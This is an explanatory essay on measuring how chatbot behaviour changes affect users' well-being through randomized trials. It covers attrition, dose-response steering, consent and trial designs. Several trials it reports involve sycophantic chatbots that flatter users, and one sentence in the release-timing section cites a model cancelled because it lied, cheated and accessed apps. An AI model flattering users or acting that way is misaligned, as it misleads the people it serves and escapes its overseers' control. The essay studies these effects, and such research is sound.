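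Two versions of the same chatbot take about the same effort to use, so if one loses more users, the change in behavior is a likely cause. The first to leave may be the vulnerable users the change was meant to protect. For example, a less flattering model may put off people who came for reassurance, and a more cautious one may put off people tired of seeing helpline numbers.

The same bias can affect an A/B test, even though the product records everything automatically. A user who leaves still has a value for some measures, such as a "no" for whether she returned the next day. But she can't rate an answer she never received, and the lack of messages from her doesn't mean she is free of distress.

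Suppose users approve of 70% of the old version's answers. Of 1,000 users given the update, 700 approve of 80% of its answers and 300 approve of 40%, for an average of 68%. If half of the 300 dissatisfied users leave, average approval among the remaining users is 73%. Their departure makes the update appear more popular than the old version, although it was slightly less popular among all 1,000 users.

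Attrition can also make an update look worse than it is. If the new version helps more people settle their quarrels and stop needing the chatbot, a larger share of the remaining users will have unresolved quarrels.

Because the company assigned the versions at random, it can treat leaving as an outcome. With about 15,000 users per group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in departures from 10% to 11%. To learn who leaves, the company can group users by their conversations before the test, which the update can't have affected. A higher departure rate doesn't show harm, since the users who left may have turned to friends, to a therapist, or to nobody.

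### Finding the people who left

A survey inside the app can't reach participants who have stopped opening it. To question them, researchers need an email address or phone number, and permission to use it, from the start of the trial.

Contacting everyone who left may be too expensive, but contacting a random subsample is often enough. In the worked example, the company could pick 50 of the 150 missing people at random and pay them well enough that 45 answer. If these 45 average 15 points, the analyst can use that average for all 150 and get (850 × 6.76 + 150 × 15) / 1,000 = 8.0, which removes the false benefit. The 10% who still don't answer leave some uncertainty, but they represent 1.5% of the updated group instead of 15%. The subsample has to be random because the people who are easiest to reach are probably the least upset.

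It is less clear how much payment helps in general. Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz found lower attrition in trials that paid participants, while *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms* found no difference between paid and unpaid assessments. In *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Young People Aged 16-25 Years*, studies that offered an incentive kept 73% of participants on average, compared with 65% for the rest. These reviews compare different trials, which may differ in ways other than payment. Researchers who pay participants should pay for answers rather than for use of the chatbot, because paying for use will change the behavior they want to observe.

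Researchers can measure some outcomes without survey responses. Simon and colleagues used health records, and wearable devices could also work. In the long-term depression study, 44.6% of the participants who stopped completing surveys after eight weeks kept sharing Fitbit data, for an average of 42 weeks. Sleep and step counts are only rough signs of how someone is doing, but they could show whether people who stopped responding were getting worse.

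For each group, researchers should report how many people they assigned, how many were still using the product at each date, how many answered, and how those who left had scored at the start. Many don't; according to Psychiatric News' *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025), only a quarter of the 79 trials reported how many participants had used the app as intended. If a company published response rates and the distribution of scores for each version, outsiders could calculate Lee's bounds.

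## Trials that randomize how the model behaves

Since 2025, researchers have published several trials that randomly assigned how each participant's chatbot behaved. Most varied how warm, flattering or personal the chatbot was and then measured outcomes such as loneliness, depression or attachment.

### Setting the dose of a behavior

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, much as a drug trial gives different groups different doses. The chatbot did this by, for example, joking, expressing feelings or claiming to have had experiences of its own.

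The easy way to do this is to write "be warm" or "be formal" in the system prompt, but prompts give coarse control and users can talk a model out of them. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the conversation so far. The researchers trained a vector v that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when added to the activations at one layer, and less likely when subtracted. The training data were about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. During a conversation, the model then runs with

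new activations = old activations + λv,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, behaves as usual. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Before the trial, 297 people rated conversations at different doses. Their ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and the model remained coherent. The researchers also simulated users who asked the model to change its style halfway through a conversation. Prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, and the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. However, that test used doses of ±1.5, stronger than any in the trial, so trial participants may have had more success changing the model's style.

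The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Participants with a warmer chatbot therefore probably had a more flattering one too, and the trial can't separate the two effects. A company that retrains a model to be warmer is likely to face the same problem.

An adjustable dose also lets researchers place real products on the scale. Kirk and colleagues had a grading model score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28. This estimate is rough because it depends on one grader's scores for 100 test prompts.

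### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults were randomly assigned to one of the five doses and asked to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Randomization also determined whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 89% completed the trial, with no sign that dropout differed between versions.

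After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and how helpful the chatbot was from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the distant ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the advantage had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the distant ones. A one-day A/B test would have recorded nearly three times the advantage that remained after a month. Helpfulness ratings for the warm and distant versions hardly differed at any point.

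Users of the warm versions were more attached. They scored 6.0 points higher on sadness that the week's conversations were over, 2.7 points higher on reliance, and 5.8 points higher on likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future. Most of these effects peaked at λ = 0.5 and were weaker at the highest dose. If the same curve applies to other models, making a typical 2025 model slightly warmer would increase attachment.

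Sadness at parting rose over the month in every group, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. To check the questionnaires against behavior, the researchers let participants say goodbye to it at the end, which took extra time for no extra pay. Overall, 44% did, but the warm and distant groups did not differ significantly, partly because many users of the most distant version also said goodbye. The behavioral evidence for attachment is therefore weaker than the evidence from the questionnaires.

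Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which covers loneliness and contact with other people, the difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). If one standard deviation is 5 points on the PHQ-9, the interval for emotional health rules out an average effect of more than about a quarter of a point.

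That is surprisingly precise for a comparison with about 800 people on each side. By the 16/d² rule, such a trial can reliably detect only effects of 0.14 standard deviations or more. The extra precision comes from adjusting for each person's score before the trial. If r is the correlation between people's scores at the start and at the end, the adjustment removes a share r² of the variance, so

n ≈ 16(1 − r²) / d².

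With r = 0.7, a trial needs about half as many people. The hypothetical update that required 4,400 people per group would need about 2,250, if participants also filled in one questionnaire before the trial began. The width of Kirk and colleagues' interval suggests that r was around 0.85 in their data, and an r that high cuts the number needed by almost three-quarters.

People randomly assigned to discuss personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to debate policy (−0.06 standard deviations, −0.11 to −0.01). Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, but it doesn't show whether the personal conversations did harm or the policy debates did good. The researchers therefore compared both groups with 1,506 other people in a second trial, who had one conversation and answered a survey about a month later. The policy group was doing better than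 these people, and the personal group was doing about the same.

However, people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and those who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for a single conversation. The same caution applies to the finding that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of use as after a single session.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for participants who liked the chatbot less over time but missed it more, which they regard as a signal of dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of participants and estimated that warm versions produce one extra case for every 23 users. But the classification depends only on whether each trend goes up or down, so it can include people whose feelings barely changed. The finding is a reason to study dependency further, but it shouldn't be read as an estimate of how many users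 become dependent.

### Three weeks with a flatterer

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a long-term test of sycophancy. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Each person in the chatbot groups was to have 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. In the chatbot groups, 84% completed all 12 sessions, and 90% of the group without a chatbot completed both surveys.

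A system prompt produced the sycophantic version. Language models tend to flatter by default, so the neutral version needed a second step that removed any validating language from its replies. For the challenging version, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which a user asked the model to point out flaws in his reasoning. Tests before the study, a grading model and the participants' own ratings confirmed that the versions behaved as intended.

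The neutral version is an important improvement on the trial by Cheng and colleagues, in which people discussed a real conflict with one of two chatbots. According to the preprint, the "non-sycophantic" chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The 0.49-point difference in willingness to make amends is therefore between a chatbot that sides with the user and one that condemns the user's actions. An update that only removes flattery would probably have a smaller effect. Realism also seems to matter, since the difference was 1.34 points in an earlier experiment where participants imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma and read a single reply.

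In a separate experiment on conflicts, Ibrahim and colleagues compared their sycophantic version with the neutral one among 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to make amends, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But together they leave some doubt about how much an ordinary reduction in flattery would help people resolve conflicts.

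After three weeks, users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version (d = 0.20). They were also more inclined to go to the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points, but they did not spend less time with other people.

This is suggestive but not strong evidence that flattery harms users. Advice-seeking was one of four primary outcomes, and the other three (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself) showed no significant difference. Satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons within each hypothesis but not across all outcomes, so the result could be due to chance.

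Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends seem less satisfying when a chatbot offers understanding so easily. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points. These results fit the explanation, but the trial randomized the chatbot's behavior, not how understood people felt. People who were unhappy with their friends for other reasons might also have felt that the chatbot understood them better by comparison.

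### Voice, topic and time in the OpenAI and MIT trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT that used the real product. Participants received specially configured ChatGPT accounts and agreed to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, an engaging voice, or a neutral, more professional voice) with three types of conversation (personal, nonpersonal or open-ended). The final analysis included 981 people.

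The comparison between the two voices is the cleanest test of a behavior change because the medium stays the same. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results, including automated checks of how each version behaved. As intended, the engaging voice responded empathetically more often than the neutral voice, in 43% of its messages compared with 29%. But text, the control condition, was the most empathetic at 47%, so comparing text with voice does not compare a plain chatbot with a warm one.

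Fang and colleagues report that both voice groups were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. But their main analysis controls for daily time spent with the chatbot, which was itself affected by the version people received. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, users of the neutral voice 5.56 and users of the engaging voice 6.16.

Controlling for something the treatment has changed can undo the benefit of randomization. Suppose half the people in each group score 3 for loneliness and half score 2, and no version affects loneliness. In the text group, the lonelier half talk for six minutes a day and the others for four, while everyone in the engaging voice group talks for six. Among people who talk for six minutes, text users average 3 and voice users average 2.5, so the voice appears to reduce loneliness. The estimated differences in loneliness in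 the real trial were only 0.03 to 0.04, so a much milder bias could explain them. Comparing everyone by assigned group, without controlling for time, would avoid the problem.

The trial's best-known finding, that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT, is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month, but there was no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out an effect of holidays or the season.

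*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same 981 people, examines whether talking to a chatbot changes whom people want to confide in. It measures the share of participants who would choose AI for discussing personal issues.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI at the start | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
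| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Nonpersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

After adjustment for starting preferences, the personal group's odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times the nonpersonal group's. The changes within each group are consistent with this. But the first column shows an 11-point gap between the two groups at the start, which is a concern because random assignment should have made them similar. With about 327 people in each group, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials.

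Exclusions may explain this result. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 1,558 withdrew or did not meet the study's rules, including 644 who missed too many daily tasks. Someone who disliked telling a chatbot about treasured memories could easily have dropped out of the personal group, but might have stayed if assigned to discuss the history of technology. If so, the people left in the personal group were more open to confiding in AI from the start. Adjusting for their starting preferences corrects only part of that difference.

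### Advice and memory

Some trials test several behavior changes at once. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults each hold one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies. The prompts for the first eight groups varied three things: whether they stressed safety, whether the advice was specific enough to act on, and whether the model had personal information about the user.

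This is a factorial design. Each version had only about 256 users, but the effect of personal information can be estimated from all eight versions, by comparing about 1,000 people who had versions with it to about 1,000 who had versions without it. One trial can therefore test all three changes using the full sample, as long as the changes don't alter one another's effects. Checking whether they do is harder, because detecting an interaction between two changes takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

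Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the chatbot access to personal information raised the rate in the problem group from 73.6% to 77.7%. Participants whose chatbot had that information also reported higher well-being. But discussing a problem lowered well-being temporarily and had no lasting benefit for it over discussing hobbies.

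The safety prompt did not measurably reduce harmful advice. There was little to reduce, since a review found potential harm in only 0.09% of the model's messages, and a filter replaced those before participants saw them. The trial therefore did not test whether safer advice leaves people better off.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested personalization over five daily conversations about relationships. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a profile from a long questionnaire, and the third's had neither. Participants rated the two personalized versions as more personal than the third, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations, but did not feel closer to them or find them more useful. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

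Closeness, usefulness and perceived competence rose over the five days in all three groups. A company that launched a memory feature and surveyed its users before and after would probably have credited the feature with these gains.

In the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, even though the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the prompt may be the cause, since it already contained instructions on how to personalize. An update can similarly affect users through a side effect of how the company made it, rather than the feature the company announces.

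Kirk and colleagues also found that memory did not improve emotional health, even though participants could easily tell whether their chatbot had memory. The well-being gain from personal information in Luettgau and colleagues' trial is thus an exception, and a company should want to see it replicated before relying on it.

### When users prefer the version that doesn't help

In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without labels and in random order. The sycophantic version was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue with. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

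| Trial | Response to the chatbot | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic version rated 9% higher in quality; users 13% more willing to return | Its users were less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Most people in the separate study chose the sycophantic version | Its users were less satisfied with their social lives |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm versions 11 points more engaging at first | More attachment, no difference in emotional health |
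| Luettgau and colleagues | Three-quarters followed the advice | No lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies |

In the first two trials, users preferred the model behavior that had worse outcomes, as they did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. In the other two, approval was a poor guide to whether people benefited. The evidence for this second problem is stronger, because the null result for emotional health in Kirk and colleagues' trial is precise. For the first problem, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and used a condemning chatbot for comparison, and Ibrahim and colleagues' result comes from an exploratory measure. A company therefore can't treat higher ratings as evidence that an update has improved its users' lives, though these trials don't establish that users generally prefer what harms them.

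One could object that if people like a warm chatbot more and it does them no harm, the company has improved the product. Warm versions also improved people's mood right after a conversation by an average of 2.5 points out of 100, though this effect shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues are concerned mainly because attachment grew without the benefits people get from friendship. Perceived understanding, which included feeling connected to the chatbot, declined by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. But missing a pleasant conversation partner is not a disorder, and the trial did not find that attachment displaced anything participants valued.

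Ratings also depend on who gives them. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. Only people who had preferred an AI rated it higher than the human, though a grading model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whichever partner people had preferred. This should matter less when a company compares two versions of a chatbot, because users of both versions have chosen to use a chatbot. But it makes existing users' ratings a poor basis for claiming that a chatbot is as supportive as a person.

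### From experimental versions to real updates

Researchers usually make their model versions very different so that an effect is easier to detect. Kirk and colleagues compared average doses of 0.75 and −0.75, a distance of 1.5. If an update moved a model by only 0.3 and the effect were proportional, sadness at parting would change by about 1.2 points instead of 6.0. If the standard deviation is 30 points, that is an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which takes 10,000 people per group to detect. The real dose-response curve bends, so the effect could be larger or smaller depending on where the model starts.

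Trials that compare realistic products tend to have too few participants to detect small effects. The trial of Woebot's generative and rule-based versions had 160 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. Kuta and colleagues' comparison of a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT was smaller and could detect a difference of about 0.51. None of the larger trials found a difference in well-being close to that size between two versions of a chatbot. A null result from either smaller trial would therefore provide almost no evidence about the effect of a typical update.

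Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o are also old models, both from 2024, and newer ones may flatter people less, or more subtly. A prompt is also a fairly crude imitation of an update, since retraining can change many behaviors at once. Still, small changes to a prompt can have noticeable effects. Stanford (2026) reports that Cheng's team could make a model more critical by telling it to begin its output with "wait a minute". Such a simple instruction would be easy to randomize.

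Participants also used the chatbots on a schedule and for pay. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants earned $100 for finishing and used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, just above the required five. Most seem to have done roughly what they were paid to do, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a warmer version would lead an ordinary user to talk for hours.

| Trial | Time with the chatbot | Final survey | Completion |
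|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | About 2 to 3 hours over 4 weeks | Last day of use | 89% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations over 3 weeks | End of the 3 weeks | 84% of chatbot users |
| Fang and colleagues | About 2.5 hours over 4 weeks | End of the 4 weeks | 39% of those who enrolled |
| Akbulut and colleagues | About 1.5 hours over 5 days | Last day of use | 90% of those who started |
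| Luettgau and colleagues | 20 minutes | 2 to 3 weeks later | About 95% |

Few participants are likely to have been in crisis. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT's users, about three of Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 participants would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Safeguards reduced the risk further. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out harmful advice, and Cheng and colleagues asked for fairly low-stakes conflicts. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, which they used only for technical problems. These precautions were right, but they make the trials weak evidence about rare and serious harms. By the rule of three, even finding no such harms among 2,028 people would be compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 700.

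Most of the trials also stopped measuring when people stopped using the chatbot. A chatbot's warmth in a single conversation had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. People who talked to a warm chatbot for four weeks were not surveyed again after they lost access to it, so it is unknown whether their attachment faded within days or led them to look for a replacement.

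## Speed, cost and consent: which changes can be put to a trial

Finding out whether people stay attached to a warm chatbot after losing it would take months, and its developer would probably have replaced the model by then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. A four-week trial that began the day GPT-6 Astra came out would have ended at about the time its successor was due.

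### The case against requiring a trial

Four weeks is also optimistic, because recruiting people, letting them use the chatbot, waiting for outcomes and analyzing the answers could easily take four months. A drug doesn't change during its trial, but a chatbot company may withdraw the version it is testing before it has the results.

Even a quick result may be hard to reuse. Retraining a model to be less affirming may also make it terser, more accurate or more likely to mention helplines, and a trial of the update measures only the combined effect of these changes. If users do better, the company won't know which changes to keep, and its next update will combine different ones.

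A trial of the hypothetical update that needed 4,400 people per group would cost $880,000 in payments alone, if everyone received the $100 that participants earned in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Having people fill in a questionnaire beforehand would cut this to about $450,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI but a significant one for a small company. If every change needed a trial, companies would have a reason to give up on small improvements, because their effects are the most expensive to detect.

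The hardest objection to a trial is that it withholds a potentially helpful change from the comparison group. Suppose a company builds a safeguard that reduces self-harm by a quarter among users whose risk is 3.1% over 18 months, the same as the outpatients in Simon and colleagues' trial. A trial large enough to detect that reduction would leave 6,900 people without the safeguard, and about 53 of them would harm themselves as a result. Anyone who is confident that the safeguard works will find that hard to justify.

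### The case for trials

Those 53 cases exist only if the safeguard works. Simon and colleagues also had good reason to expect their skills program to work, but the patients offered it harmed themselves more often. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculates from OpenAI's percentages that 1.2 million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that indicate plans to harm themselves. If 1.2 million people had the outpatients' risk, and a safeguard raised that risk by a quarter, about 9,300 more would harm themselves over 18 months. Without a comparison group, the company might never detect the increase.

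Milder harms also add up. By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users, so an update that leaves one user in 10,000 worse off affects 90,000 people.

Cost is a weaker objection for a company that already runs A/B tests, because its main extra expense would be surveying users about how they are doing. The company's own confidence in an update is a poor substitute for that survey. About two-thirds of promising ideas failed in the A/B tests that Kohavi and colleagues described, and OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it.

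After OpenAI's October 2025 announcement, Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish data within six months or a year on whether its changes had reduced the harms it was tracking. OpenAI's February update describes parental controls, a planned feature for alerting a trusted contact, and new tests with simulated conversations, but no trial of how users fared.

On balance, the objections make a good case against requiring a trial of every update. They are much less persuasive when a company announces that an update has helped people, because a company that can't afford a trial can make a weaker claim.

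### Designs for a product that keeps changing

Several trial designs cope with frequent updates, and each could test the chatbot that asks a user how her sister saw the quarrel.

Companies often release updates in stages, so the cheapest trial design is to randomize the order in which users get them. Suppose a company randomly divides a million users into five waves of 200,000 and gives the less affirming version to another wave every two weeks. In week 8, just before the last wave gets it, the company asks a sample from each wave how well they now get along with the last person they quarreled with. The waves have by then used the new version for 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 weeks, so the survey can show whether a benefit grows or fades. With 2,000 replies per wave, comparing the first wave with the last can detect an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. Everyone eventually gets the update, but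 the comparison group disappears when the last wave gets it, so a two-day rollout can't show how the update affects relationships a month later.

A long-run holdout extends the comparison. If 50,000 users stay on the affirming style for six months and a fifth of them answer a survey, a company can detect a difference of 0.04 standard deviations from an equally large sample of everyone else. To avoid leaving these users with a less safe product, it can give them every fix for dangerous answers and hold back only the changes in tone. A holdout that misses several updates can't show which of them caused a difference, but it does test the company's way of updating its chatbot, which will probably outlast any single version.

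In a micro-randomized trial, researchers randomize the response each time a relevant moment comes up. Whenever a user describes a quarrel, the software tosses a coin to decide whether the chatbot asks about the other person's side, and the next day the app asks whether she has been in touch with that person. Because each user experiences both responses, stable differences between users drop out of the comparison. Suppose that each person has m such moments, that ρ is the share of the variation in answers due to stable differences between people, and that the remaining variation is independent from one moment to the next. Then, roughly,

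people needed = people needed in a trial that assigns and measures each person once × (1 − ρ)/m.

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations normally takes 3,200 people in total. With ρ = 0.5 and ten moments each, it takes 160.

Few people have ten quarrels in a month, so the design is better suited to things that happen often, such as how the chatbot replies when a user sounds low. It also measures only short-term effects. If the chatbot challenges a user on Monday, the user may describe Tuesday's quarrel differently, and the trial averages over whatever the chatbot did in earlier conversations. The result therefore applies to asking the question now and then, and could differ if the chatbot asked it every time.

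A standing trial, which medical researchers call a platform trial, does not have to be set up again for each new treatment. In the RECOVERY trial, run in British hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers added and dropped drugs as results came in. About three months after enrolling its first patients, the trial had shown that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives among the sickest patients, and that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not.

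A chatbot company could recruit a permanent panel of users who agree to be assigned to different versions and to answer the same questions every month. The less affirming version would enter the trial when it was ready, and later versions would follow. With 2,250 people per group, testing three new versions separately against the current one takes 13,500 people, while testing them together with a shared comparison group takes 9,000. Analysts should compare each version's users only with people assigned to the current version during the same period, since mood and news change over the year. Answering monthly questions about their relationships may also make panel members different from ordinary users.

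Finally, researchers can test a behavior instead of a model. They would write down a rule, such as "ask how the other person saw it before taking a side", apply it to several models, and randomize people both to a model and to having the rule or not. This deals with bundled updates, because within each model only the rule differs. It also suggests how far the result will carry over. Let μ be the rule's average effect, SE the standard error of that average, and τ the standard deviation of the true effect across models. The effect in the next model should then usually fall within

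μ ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²).

Suppose the average effect μ is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02, and the standard deviation of effects across models, τ, is 0.05. The interval for the average effect then runs from 0.06 to 0.14, but the interval for the next model runs from about −0.01 to 0.21. The rule clearly helps on average but might do nothing in the next model. With only three or four models, the estimate of τ would be poor, and an interval that accounted for this would be wider. When a new model comes out, the company also has to check that it follows the rule, which offline tests do well.

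### When an earlier trial can cover a new version

A company may be able to skip a new trial if an earlier one has validated a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. Suppose a trial found that reducing the share of replies that endorse the user's side of a dispute from 60% to 40% raised the share of users who made up with the other person from 30% to 34%. A later version reduces endorsement from 40% to 35%. If the relationship is linear, the share who make up will rise by another percentage point. A trial to confirm that would need about 36,000 people per group, so it is reasonable to rely on the earlier trial if the new version resembles what researchers tested.

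It wouldn't be reasonable if the new version endorsed the user's side in only 5% of replies. The straight line predicts a gain of seven points, but nobody has tested such an unsupportive chatbot on people, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial most effects of warmth on attachment peaked at a middle dose. How the company lowers the figure also matters, because a model that lectures users instead of endorsing them gets the same score as one that asks a thoughtful question. Training on the score makes shortcuts like lecturing more likely.

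A treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still harm patients, as happened in cardiology. Heart attack survivors with many irregular extra beats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats. In the 1980s the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomized patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Of 755 patients who took two of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. The drugs evidently had another effect on the heart that counting beats could not detect. Similarly, a less affirming chatbot might improve how people handle quarrels but also discourage some of them from confiding in anyone.

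A company should therefore rely on a surrogate only for a set period. It could repeat the full trial once a year, and sooner if it changes the underlying model or how it trains the behavior.

### Equipoise, and safeguards that nobody wants to withhold

Medical ethicists generally accept randomization when informed experts disagree about which treatment is better, which they call clinical equipoise. Responses to people in crisis often meet this condition. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's safety systems lead, told Platformer that pressing a button to reach help might be easier than switching to a phone app, and that the company needed to do much more work with experts to understand "the ideal path forward". A company unsure which is better can fairly randomize users between a button and a phone number. It can't give one group no help, because hardly any expert would consider that as good.

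When a company believes a feature works, it can leave the feature open to everyone and randomize the invitation. The trusted contact feature that OpenAI announced in February lets adults name someone to receive a notification if they may need support. Suppose that 30% of invited users name a contact and 10% of the others find the feature themselves. If 1% more of the invited group get help in a bad week, the effect on those who named a contact because of the invitation is

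0.01 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 5 percentage points.

This assumes that the invitation affects people only by changing whether they use the feature, and not, for example, by reminding them to call a friend. Because the invitation changes the behavior of only a fifth of users, the average effect is diluted, and the trial needs about 25 times as many people as one that could switch the feature on and off.

| Change | What a company can reasonably randomize |
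|---|---|
| The model stops giving instructions for suicide | Nothing; everyone should get the fix at once |
| A trusted contact feature | The invitation to set it up |
| A crisis button in place of a phone number | The two versions, because both offer help |
| Less affirming replies about quarrels | The style, by user or by conversation |
| A new general-purpose model that has passed safety tests | The date on which each user gets it |

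### Consent

In January 2012, Facebook ran a one-week experiment on the news feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words, though the largest effect was only about 0.02 standard deviations. Facebook had not asked the users whether they wanted to take part, and the researchers treated acceptance of its data use policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about the lack of consent and of any chance to opt out.

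Koko met a similar reaction in January 2023, when its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that the service had used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to help write support messages for about 4,000 people. Recipients rated these messages higher than ones that people wrote alone. But Morris said the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped to write them, and many readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden GPT-3's role from recipients. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and that users knew about it. Koko was criticized on ethical grounds for experimenting on people, but the ratings are weak evidence about GPT-3's effect because the helpers could choose when to use it.

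The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argues that such reactions are often inconsistent. Facebook's software was already choosing which posts everyone saw, and the company could have given all its users either altered feed without much protest. Meyer, Heck and colleagues tested this idea in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), with 5,873 people in 16 studies. In one scenario, a hospital director tries to reduce infections by printing a safety checklist on doctors' badges or by hanging it on the wall. Most participants did not object to either policy, but more of them objected when the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. If people feel the same way about chatbots, a company that changes everyone's version on a hunch will get less criticism than one that runs a trial to find out whether the change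 does harm.

Researchers dispute how general this aversion is. In experiments by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. A user can also have good reasons to treat a study differently from an ordinary update. Researchers may want to read her private conversations or contact her later, and she may doubt that a company will stop an experiment that is good for business. Meyer argues persuasively that untested changes are not ethically safer, but it doesn't follow that companies can experiment without consent.

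A workable compromise is to ask users once whether they will take part in comparisons of versions that an independent ethics committee considers acceptable. The trial can stay blinded, and the follow-up survey would require their cooperation anyway. People who agree will differ from those who don't. A company will also still have to decide what to do about children and people in acute crisis, who may be unable to give meaningful consent and would need more protection than a consent checkbox provides, such as oversight by an ethics committee and monitoring for harm.

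### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects trials of software that it regulates as a medical device. Whether software is a device depends on its intended use. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for its advisers, explains that the agency infers intended use from a company's statements and from the product's design and distribution. A chatbot intended to treat depression is a device, but software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to any disease isn't. The agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers a coping "skill of the day" to people with a psychiatric diagnosis.

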